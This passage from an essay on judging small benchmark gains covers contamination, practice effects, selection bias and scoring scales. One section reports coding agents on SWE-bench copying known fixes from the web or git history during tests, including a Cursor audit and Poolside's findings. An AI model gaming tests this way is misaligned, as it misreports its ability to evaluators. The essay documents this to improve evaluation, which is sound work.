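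Another option is to drop the questions that every strong model gets right. From CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics questions, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra now leads on the other 40 with 72%.

Dropping questions on which the models had the same results makes the gap between them look larger without adding evidence. If 30 of 70 questions are dropped for this reason, a two-point gap becomes 3.5 points, but the models still differ on the same questions, so the sign test gives the same p-value.

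Choosing questions by earlier models' results can also favour newer models. If an evaluator kept only the 100 questions that A missed, A would score 0% and B 30%, because the selection discards the 20 questions that A got right and B got wrong. CritPt reduces this problem by using seven models, but its subset still keeps questions that were hard for those models and may discard some that only a newer model would miss.

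### Private tests and replacements

Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks, on 27 October 2026. It cleaned some tests, chose harder subsets, removed three benchmarks and added two. Questions that are private or have held-out answers now account for 60% of the index.

Keeping a test private makes it harder for developers to train on the questions, but also for outsiders to find errors. FrontierMath was almost entirely private, and errors in 42% of its problems remained for well over a year, until the second version. A private test therefore needs independent reviewers with access to the questions.

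Even a cleaned, private and very difficult test can saturate quickly. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% and solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said Astra's solution was close to his own, whereas earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts. This saturation is welcome because the models really can do the task.

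Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems, which gives its score of 97.6%. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 36, according to OpenAI's table, so Astra's lead of almost ten points is four problems. The two models missed so few problems that the difference would not be significant on the sign test, however their misses overlap. The Tier 4 results are therefore much stronger evidence that Astra can solve these problems than that it ranks above Claude Fable 5.1.

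Epoch AI suggests making tests last longer by giving up at least one of four conveniences: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and tasks that human experts can do. Giving up any of these takes more time or money. FrontierMath Erdős gives up tasks that human experts can do, and running GPT-6 Astra once on each problem cost roughly $20,000. Further attempts with larger budgets raised the total cost to more than $220,000 and the number of problems solved from two to five.

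Tests with expensive questions are usually short. The table below gives results from four tests in the revised Artificial Analysis index. The last column uses Wang's rule of thumb, which assumes one answer per question, so repeated attempts would lower its values somewhat.

| Test | Questions | Best score | Lead over second place | Approximate gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt, hard subset | 40 | 72% | 3 points | 14 points |
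| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 63% | 4 points | 12 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 46% | 4 points | 9 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 68% | 4 points | 3 points |

All four benchmarks leave plenty of room for higher scores, but only HLE-Diamond, a difficult academic test, has enough questions to make a four-point lead convincing. On CritPt, a two-point gain would amount to less than one question. A developer who switches to a harder test because scores on the old one are near the maximum may therefore still be unable to detect a small gain.

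### What a new test costs in comparability

When a benchmark is revised, new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on an older version of the Artificial Analysis index and 57 on the revised one, although the model had not become worse. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one whose developer releases or plans to release its parameters) was 3 points on the last version before the revision and 12 on the new one. Perhaps scores on the old tests were too close to the maximum to show the full difference, or perhaps the new tests happen to favour closed models. The wider gap is not evidence that open models had suddenly fallen behind.

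Regularly replacing a benchmark's questions causes the same difficulty. First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, writes ten new problems for each round. First Proof (2026) reports that two systems each solved two more problems in October than in the previous round. The systems may have improved, but the new problems may also have been easier, and with so few problems it's hard to tell.

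Evaluators can connect old scores to new ones by running older models on the new test, but this costs money and may be impossible once a company has withdrawn a model. Artificial Analysis re-scored only the newest models on the revised index. The website Globaia, which had used the index to chart progress since 2023, had to switch to another source of data in November 2026.

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, using models that have been tested on more than one of them. If several models score 80% on an old benchmark and 40% on a new one, the new one must be harder, and a model tested only on the new one can be placed on the same scale. Artificial Analysis now has a similar Progress Index for comparing models released years apart.

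These scales are useful for following progress over years but too coarse for a gain like B's. Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from models' results, and adding new results can shift earlier scores by a few points. A single scale can also hide differences between skills. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

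B's developer has a simpler solution, because it still has model A and can run both models on any new test. That test would need room above A's score and enough questions to detect a two-point gain.

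## Ruling out gains from exposure to the test

Another advantage of a newly written test is that neither A nor B can have seen its questions. On a public test, B could score higher than A without being any better at similar tasks. B might have been trained on the questions or on that kind of test, its developer might have tried many versions and chosen one that scored well by luck, or B might find the answers during the test.

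| What raised the score | Sign | Check that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised questions | The model can complete a question after seeing only part of it | Test both models on questions written after their training |
| Practice with the format or type of task | The lead disappears when the same questions come in another format | Give both models the same practice, then test them again |
| Repeated tuning against the test | The lead appears on the test used in development but not on similar ones | Test the final versions once on questions kept aside |
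| Looking up answers during the test | The score jumps on one test, and the logs show the model reading the solution | Rerun both models with the sources of answers sealed off |

B is model A after further training, so both retain whatever A memorised in pre-training. Comparing their scores doesn't necessarily cancel the effect of that memorisation, because further training can make a memorised answer easier to retrieve. B may then score higher because of exposure that A also had.

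### Memorised questions

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can raise scores a great deal. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes small models that reached strong leaderboard scores after training on public test sets but had no meaningful ability on other tasks. Exposure doesn't always help, though. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, flagged 38% of the questions in the science benchmark ARC as contaminated. Across the benchmarks it checked, flagged questions tended to be easier for models, but on two of them they were slightly harder than the rest.

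Researchers can detect memorised questions by giving a model the first part of each question and checking whether it reproduces the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to several models. One MATH-500 question asks, for how many positive integers n > 1 is 2²⁴ a perfect nth power? Given only the words up to "n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest exactly and then gave the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B produced a different question.

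The table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a question exactly from its first 60%:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions correctly, although they were missing two-fifths of their text. Its ability to complete questions disappeared on the two tests from 2025, which came out after the model. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 questions were in its training data.

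The method requires withholding a large part of each question and testing a second model for comparison. When the researchers showed 80% of each question, Qwen completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 questions and Llama completed three, presumably because the last few words of a mathematics problem are often predictable. Failure to complete the text doesn't rule out exposure to the test, since a model may have memorized an answer without the wording.

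### Memory or existing skill

Shao's group raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by training it with random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes those gains mainly to contamination. To test this, the researchers generated random arithmetic expressions that could not have been in any training data, then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with five and ten steps. Accurate rewards improved the model steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable improvement.

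They also propose a mechanism. The training algorithm stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved more than 20% from its old value. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit takes effect and random rewards raise the token's probability on balance. For a token at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. Both can take effect, so the upward and downward changes roughly cancel. Random rewards would therefore strengthen answers that the model already strongly favours, including memorised ones.

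Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the truncation test in *Mirage or Method?*, presented at ICLR in 2026, and also found signs of contamination in Qwen on MATH-500. But they disagree that contamination causes the surprising reinforcement learning results. They think these results appear when the model is already good at the task, which they measure by whether it finds a correct answer within several attempts.

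Their best evidence comes from a set of logic questions called Operation, on which neither Qwen nor Llama could complete a single truncated question. Training with random rewards still raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 27.2% to 53.6%, and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%. On SynLogic, a set of puzzles that Qwen could hardly solve, random rewards raised its score from 1.5% to 10.2%, while correct rewards raised it to 42.6%.

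So contamination isn't necessary for random rewards to work. The arithmetic experiment doesn't contradict this, because Qwen was weak at long calculations and *Mirage or Method?* would also predict failure there. However, some of the gain on Operation may have come from answer format, since rewarding a readable format alone raised Qwen's score by ten points. Neither paper shows how much of the MATH-500 gain came from memory and how much from skill that Qwen already had.

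On either account, a gain by a Qwen2.5 model on MATH-500 is weak evidence that training taught it something new. Both papers also report large gains from correct rewards on uncontaminated tasks that the model had been bad at, which are much better evidence.

### New, later and reworded questions

Generated questions like the arithmetic expressions are certain to be new, but they test a much narrower skill than MATH-500 does. A model could improve at long calculations without improving at geometry.

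A time-split test compares a model's results on questions published before and after its training. In the AIME results above, for example, Qwen completed a fifth of the 2024 questions and none from 2025. Accuracy is harder to interpret than completion because one year's exam may be harder than another's, so it is better to compare the new model's lead over its starting model on each exam than the fall in either model's score. OpenThinker and its starting model both scored lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, but OpenThinker led by about 18 points on each, so the later exam gave no reason to doubt the gain.

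This comparison is too imprecise for a gain as small as B's. The standard error of B's lead is 1.4 points on the old questions and would be about the same on 500 new ones, so the standard error of the change in the lead would be √(1.4² + 1.4²), or 2.0 points. Even if the lead vanished on the new questions, chance could easily explain the change. A better test is whether B leads on new questions at all, using a set large enough to detect a two-point lead.

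Rewording existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. If a model has memorised the original wording, its score should fall when the wording changes. But a reworded question can also be harder or less clear, and models are sensitive to phrasing even when they have memorised nothing. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that rewording turns some wrong answers right as well as some right answers wrong. Memorisation would explain only the right answers that become wrong. An evaluator should therefore count both kinds of change, and should suspect memorisation much more when 40 answers become wrong and 5 become right than when 40 become wrong and 35 become right.

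### Practice with the type of test

A model can also gain from practising the kind of question used in a benchmark, without seeing the actual questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They don't regard it as cheating. Developers have good reasons to include questions and answers in pre-training, or to choose training data by how well it improves benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) takes a quite direct approach, selecting pre-training documents by their similarity to benchmark examples.

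Dominguez-Olmedo's group tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices. Newer models often use more computation, so the researchers fitted this equation:

score = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is pre-training compute, c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

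Then they fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose advantage fell to half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from zero.

Two further experiments support their explanation. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned only the older models, which then outscored their untuned versions by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' earlier advantage. Giving both versions further practice removed the difference. In the second, the researchers changed the format of ARC and HellaSwag. Evaluators usually score these benchmarks by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and newer models had no significant advantage in this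 format. When the options appeared as a lettered list, as in MMLU, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Their lead on MMLU disappeared when the lettered list was removed. Practice at multiple choice explains this pattern much better than memorised questions would.

A developer can apply the same correction to A and B:

1. Collect practice questions of the same type as the benchmark, and remove any that appear in it.
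2. Fine-tune copies of A and B on the same data, with settings that suit each, until more practice no longer helps.
3. Test both copies and compare B's new lead with its old one.

If B still leads after both models get the same practice, unequal practice probably doesn't explain the gain. If the lead vanishes, the result is less clear, because practice can teach the skill as well as the format. This is a minor concern for MMLU, where the practice data had little to do with the knowledge tested, but 600,000 worked mathematics problems may well have taught the older models some mathematics. A user might also value B's readiness to answer without extra training, but equalizing practice addresses the claim that B has more of the underlying ability.

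The choice of practice data also affects scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small Qwen model on samples from four reasoning datasets, and its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose a correction that needs no practice set. The model first trains on a single solved example to learn the format. It then trains on the benchmark's questions without their answers, treating its own most frequent answer to each question as correct.

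Before this treatment, published reasoning-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After it, the gap nearly disappeared. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model, kept a consistent lead, so the treatment does not erase all differences between models.

Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training on half the MATH-500 questions and testing on the other half, and the scores were almost the same. Memory may still have contributed, because Qwen may have seen both halves in pre-training. The 27 points also come from scores in earlier papers, some of which used baselines that were too low. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that most of those versions gained much reasoning ability.

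The treatment has little effect when a model starts with almost no skill. In *Mirage or Method?*, training Qwen on its own most frequent answers raised its SynLogic score from 1.5% to only 1.8%, whereas training with correct rewards raised it to 42.6%. A real gain of that kind would remain after the correction.

### Repeated tuning against the same test

A developer who tests many versions of a model on one benchmark and keeps the best is fitting the model to that benchmark, even if the questions never enter the training data. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) points out that this happens with hidden tests too, because every reported score gives the developer some information about the questions.

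The more versions the developer tries, the more the best score overstates the winner's ability. For the best of 100 equally good prompts or settings, the excess averages about 2.5 standard errors. If the standard error is one point, that is about 2.5 points, which is more than B's lead. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls the difference between the winner's score and its performance on new data the "winner's curse".

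In practice, the damage is often smaller than this suggests. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* cites an analysis of more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a site where entrants repeatedly submit models to a hidden test. The analysis found little evidence of severe overfitting. Models also kept their ranking on the rebuilt version of ImageNet. Selection probably doesn't explain large differences between models, but it could explain a two-point difference, and readers can't rule that out unless the developer says how many versions it tried.

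The best safeguard is to set some questions aside before tuning begins and use them once, on the final versions of A and B. When there are too few questions for that, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* splits them at random many times, each time using one part to weight the candidate versions and the other to compute the score. This corrects only for choosing among finished candidates. If engineers wrote the candidates after studying the model's mistakes on every question, the comparison needs new questions.

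### Looking up the answer during the test

None of the checks so far would reveal a model that looks up the answer during the test. This requires tools, which coding agents have. SWE-bench and its successors use real bugs that programmers have already fixed, so the solution may be on the web or in the project's git history, the record of every change to its code.

In 2026 Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own coding model, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro. Jain describes the audit in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An AI auditor read 731 records of Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting, without knowing which attempts had passed, and judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix. Most often the agent found the corrected code on the public web and copied it almost word for word.

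Cursor then removed the git history and blocked internet access except to a list of software package sites. Scores fell from 87.1% to 73.0% for Opus 4.8 and from 74.7% to 54.0% for Cursor's own Composer 2.5.

The 63% comes to roughly 400 tasks, but Opus solved only about 100 fewer once the environment was sealed. It could evidently solve most of the tasks whose answers it had looked up without doing so. The sealed score is the better measure of its ability to fix bugs, though blocking the web may also have removed documentation that a programmer could legitimately use.

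Cursor sells one of the products tested in this study, competes with the makers of the other models, and prefers its own benchmark. But it reported the largest drop for its own model, which makes the study more credible. Jain also notes that the drops depend on the prompt, and that Cursor copied the tasks before SWE-bench's maintainers fixed them by removing future changes from the history.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) at Amazon's AWS AI Labs report a separate audit in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*. They blocked internet access throughout and ran each model five times on the 731 tasks, with and without the future git history. Removing the history lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 6.9 points and GPT-5.4's by 3.3, but most models' scores hardly changed. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports a similar experiment on SWE-bench Multilingual, in which Opus 4.7 lost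 8.0 points and none of the eight models gained.

These results confirm that agents use the git history, but they don't reproduce Cursor's 63%, most of which came from the web. The two audits also differ on Opus 4.6, which lost less than a point in Cursor's. Different prompts and harnesses could explain that, and an agent with no web access may search the history more. In late 2025 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified and found only two successful look-ups, both by OpenAI's o3. The rate of look-ups depends on the model and the set-up, so an evaluator can't assume that the rate from another audit applies to their own test.

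Look-ups can create an apparent gain between successive models, as these leads in percentage points show:

| Later and earlier model | Test and source | Lead with access | Lead when sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro, Gupta and colleagues | 2.9 | −3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro, Gupta and colleagues | 3.5 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.2 Codex | SWE-bench Pro, Gupta and colleagues | 4.7 | 3.9 |
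| Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.7, maximum effort | SWE-bench Multilingual, Jain | 6.4 | 1.6 |

The margin of error on each SWE-bench Pro lead is a little over two points. Opus 4.6 went from a small lead over its predecessor to a small deficit, Sonnet 4.6 lost its lead, and Codex kept most of its lead. Someone who saw only the scores with access could not have told these cases apart.

A sudden jump on one benchmark is a useful warning. The AI company Poolside became suspicious when its model rose sharply in the SWE-bench Pro ranking without a similar gain elsewhere, according to its *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. Its engineers traced the jump to the git history and removed that history, then found that the agent had other ways to bypass the tasks.

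An evaluator who seals the environment therefore still needs to read the records of what the agent did. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a suitable sealed environment, with no network access and no git history after the date of the bug report. If a test is meant to measure how well an agent searches for information, the evaluator should leave access open and describe the result as a combined score for search and coding.

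## Working out what the size of the gain means

Suppose model B's lead survives all of these checks, and on new questions of the same kind B answers 82% correctly and A 80%. The two-point gain could still reflect either a small improvement or a large one. B may have become slightly more reliable at something A could nearly always do, or it may have learned a technique that A never used and that ten of the 500 questions happen to require.

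*General capability*, an online essay from 2026, argues that no existing measure of AI can settle such questions. Saying how much better B is requires an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same difference. Degrees Celsius are an interval scale because warming from 10 to 11 degrees is the same change as warming from 30 to 31. A benchmark score is also an interval scale, but only for the number of questions answered correctly, and people usually want to know something else, such as how good the model is at mathematics.

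A loose connection between score and ability is enough to rank models. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but we can't conclude that the first person is 50% better unless scores rise in exact proportion to ability.

The essay's examples show that a gain's practical value can be far from proportional to its size. An autopilot that gives the right control inputs 60% of the time is as useless as one that does so 40% of the time, so that 20-point gain is trivial, but whether anyone can fly with it depends on the last fraction of a percentage point. In scientific research, by contrast, a model that made a breakthrough in 2% of its attempts would be extraordinary, and a rise from 60% to 62% would matter much less.

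The claim about order is fairly well supported, since rankings changed little on the rebuilt ImageNet and the corrected FrontierMath. But two models with different strengths, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, may rank differently on different tasks.

The claim about distance is harder to dispute mathematically, because any stretching of the scale that keeps the models in order fits the same ranking. But it matters less for narrow claims. If a company has 10,000 support requests a month that resemble the benchmark's questions, and every failure costs the same, a two-point gain means 200 fewer failures a month. The score then measures almost exactly what the company cares about. The essay recommends replacing questions about general capability with specific ones like this.

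### Points, errors and odds

There are at least three reasonable ways to express a two-point gain. The first is in points, and the second is as the share of the earlier model's errors that the later model removes. The third uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% success rate is odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds is the log-odds.

| Gain | Share of errors removed | Odds multiplied by | Increase in log-odds |
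|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2% | 2.04 | 0.71 |
| 50% to 52% | 4% | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| 80% to 82% | 10% | 1.14 | 0.13 |
| 97% to 99% | 67% | 3.06 | 1.12 |

The share of errors is a useful measure for someone who has to find and repair the failures. Model A leaves that person 20 failures in every hundred tasks, and model B leaves 18. A rise from 97% to 99% reduces the failures from three per hundred tasks to one.

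Test designers often prefer to measure gains in log-odds. In the simplest statistical model of a test, the log-odds of a right answer equal the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty, so a given increase in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds wherever the test-taker starts. By this measure, going from 97% to 99% is more than eight times as large a gain as going from 80% to 82%. Which of two gains is larger can also depend on the measure. A rise from 50% to 60% is five times as many percentage points as a rise from 97% to 99%, but it adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while the rise from 97% to 99% adds 1.12.

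All three also depend on the other questions in the test. Suppose 250 of the 500 questions are so easy that both models always get them right. On the other 250, A scores 60% and B 64%. Without the easy questions, B's lead doubles to four points and its increase in log-odds rises from 0.13 to 0.17, but it still removes a tenth of A's errors. The share of errors removed is therefore the safest of the three when a benchmark may contain many easy questions.

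Faulty questions can distort the share of errors removed, especially near the top of the scale. On a 500-question test, a rise from 97% to 99% cuts errors from 15 to five, a reduction of two thirds. But if five questions are faulty and both models miss them, the later model has removed all 10 of the real errors. The same five questions would hardly change the comparison of A and B, where B would remove 10 errors out of 95 instead of 10 out of 100.

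Converting a gain from points to a percentage change in errors adds no evidence. B's 95% interval, from −0.8 to +4.8 points, becomes a range from 4% more errors than A to 24% fewer. Developers can choose whichever unit sounds most impressive, so a reader who sees "a third of the errors" should work out the two scores behind it.

### Small gains over many steps

The share of errors is particularly informative about long tasks. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing t steps is p multiplied by itself t times. Setting this equal to a target success rate s and solving for t gives the longest task the model completes at that rate:

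t = ln(s)/ln(p)

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 | Almost zero |
| 82% | 3.5 | Almost zero |
| 97% | 23 | 5% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 61% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task that a model can complete half the time. When accuracy is close to 100%, that length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. The same half-point gain raises the success rate on a 100-step task by 24 points. Gains at lower accuracy add much less length. If the questions that A and B answered were steps in a chain, B's two extra points would add less than half a step.

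*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can make steady progress look like a slowdown. As task length doubles from one step to 32, each doubling requires a smaller gain in accuracy per step than the one before: from 50% to 71%, then to 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%.

They then tested how long models could keep going on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that mapped five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models were Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answering without written reasoning.

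All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant success rate of 99%, that would have taken 69 turns, so accuracy must have fallen after the first turn. Larger models went considerably more turns without a mistake than smaller ones, although their first-step scores barely differed.

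To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, and varied how many were wrong. With a perfect history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, presumably because the text had become so long. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more mistakes. Seeing its own mistakes makes a model more likely to make others, which the researchers call self-conditioning. The effect also appeared in larger models, but not in models that reasoned in writing before each answer.

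Written reasoning also let models complete much longer tasks in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 failed to complete four steps, while R1, the reasoning version, completed more than 100. GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432. By the formula, this fivefold difference means GPT-5 made about a fifth as many errors per step as Claude Sonnet 4. On a test of single steps, their scores would differ by a small fraction of a percentage point.

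Real tasks break the formula's assumptions in ways that can make its estimates too low or too high. Mistakes may cluster in certain tasks. Suppose a model succeeds at 99.9% of steps in half its tasks and 98.1% in the other half. Its average is still 99%, but it now completes 60% of 69-step tasks instead of 50%, and the task length it completes half the time rises from 69 steps to about 115. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from a nonprofit that tests AI agents, shows this clustering in practice. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

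Self-correction changes this calculation more. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps but fixes half of them, its effective error rate is 0.5%, and it can complete tasks twice as long without getting better at first attempts. If B has learned to check its work, the benefit on long tasks could be much greater than a test of short questions suggests. But checking can also spoil correct work. Right steps outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1 here, so a model that wrongly changes just 0.5% of its right steps loses almost all of that gain.

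### Whether abilities appear suddenly

The same arithmetic is central to a dispute about whether language models acquire abilities all at once. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In one of its examples, the smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero on tasks such as adding three-digit numbers, and scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

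Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and gets credit only if all ten are right. As accuracy per symbol rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, the score rises from 0.6% to 2.8%, 11% and 35%. On a chart, the score stays near zero and then climbs sharply, even though the model improved steadily.

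Researchers rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many tokens separated each answer from the correct one, and the sharp rise in scores became gradual. Using larger test sets, they also found that the small models did better than chance. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the reported jumps appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only when the right option has the highest probability. The researchers also produced artificial jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

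The 2022 paper had already said that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress, but that this probably didn't explain everything. In a blog post replying to the criticism, Jason Wei, its first author, argued that the strict score is often the one that matters. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is no use to them. This seems right, but it is a different claim, because a model's usefulness can change suddenly as a result of a gradual change in what it does.

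Later work found that some jumps remain even when scores give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plotted test results against how well each model predicted text. Even with partial credit, models stayed at chance on several tests, including MMLU, until their prediction error fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for jumps. On some tasks, training runs that differ only in their random seed either learn the skill or don't, and larger models succeed more often. If a researcher trains only one model at each size, a gradual rise in the chance of success can look like a threshold.

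Another objection to the softer scores is that a smooth curve is easy to find once the results are known. But these scores have also had some success at predicting results in advance. Heineman's group, for example, used them with small models to predict which training data would suit larger ones. On the evidence so far, strict scoring explains many of the reported jumps, but not all.

In 2026, *General capability* applied the compounding argument to tests of coding agents. If a long task is a chain of small actions, small differences in reliability between models become large differences in the share of long tasks they complete. A benchmark of long tasks will then show faster progress than one of short tasks, even if the models improve at a constant rate.

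Suppose a developer reports that an earlier model scored 3% on a test, a later one scored 35%, and the later model can therefore do something new. The first thing to check is whether the test gives partial credit. If it doesn't, anyone with the saved outputs can often add it, for example by counting the steps each model got right before its first mistake, or the share of tests each program passed. If the earlier model got 70% of the steps right and the later one 90%, the later model can complete a task that the earlier one usually couldn't, but it has no obviously new skill. If the earlier model got almost none of the steps right, the claim is much stronger.

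A gap between two models' scores, however large, can't show that an ability appeared suddenly. That claim is about how scores changed between the two models, so it requires results from several models or checkpoints in between.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, uses a version of the log-odds reading. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

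expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its index value), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly the score rises as models improve. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Epoch AI estimates all three from a table of results that currently covers 41 benchmarks.

Rearranging the formula shows that a gain in index points is the increase in log-odds divided by the slope. The next table applies this to two benchmarks that Epoch AI rates as equally difficult, WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles:

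| Gain | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 82% | 1.6 index points | 0.6 index points |
| 97% to 99% | 14 index points | 5.3 index points |

A two-point gain can therefore correspond to anything from 0.6 to 14 index points. For comparison, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and in November 2026 it gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174. These single-test conversions are only illustrations, because Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% to calculate an index value.

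The two fixed models set the zero and the size of the unit, so the ratio of two index values is meaningless. Epoch AI does say the scale is linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability* objects that this is true only because Epoch AI chose that S-shaped curve for every benchmark, and that other curves would fit about as well. It concedes that a different curve would change the details more than the overall trend.

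A more serious problem, according to the essay, is that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. The essay estimates that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Many of them test mathematics and coding, at which newer models excel. Some of the apparent speed-up in AI progress since 2024 could therefore come from the tests. Epoch AI finds a clear acceleration on several measures, which coincides with the first reasoning models, but warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. The essay's alternative explanation is consistent with the data but has not been established.

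The latest version of the index uses Bayesian statistics. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Each model except the two fixed ones now has a 90% credible interval, a range that contains its true value with 90% probability if the formula and its other assumptions are right. Each interval describes a model's position relative to the two fixed models.

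The interval does not account for uncertainty about the formula itself, which is greatest near the ceiling. A perfect score would imply infinite capability, so Epoch AI first lowers it to 99.9%. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice. Under the formula, a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI, taken alone, puts a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% puts it only 22 points above.

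### METR's time horizons

METR uses a unit that is easier to understand, the time a task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them, which is usually much less.

To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

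Score rises with the logarithm of the horizon, so equal gains in score multiply the horizon by equal amounts. *General capability* estimates that each extra six percentage points on METR's tasks roughly doubles the horizon. A two-point gain would then lengthen it by about a quarter, whether it started at one minute or ten hours.

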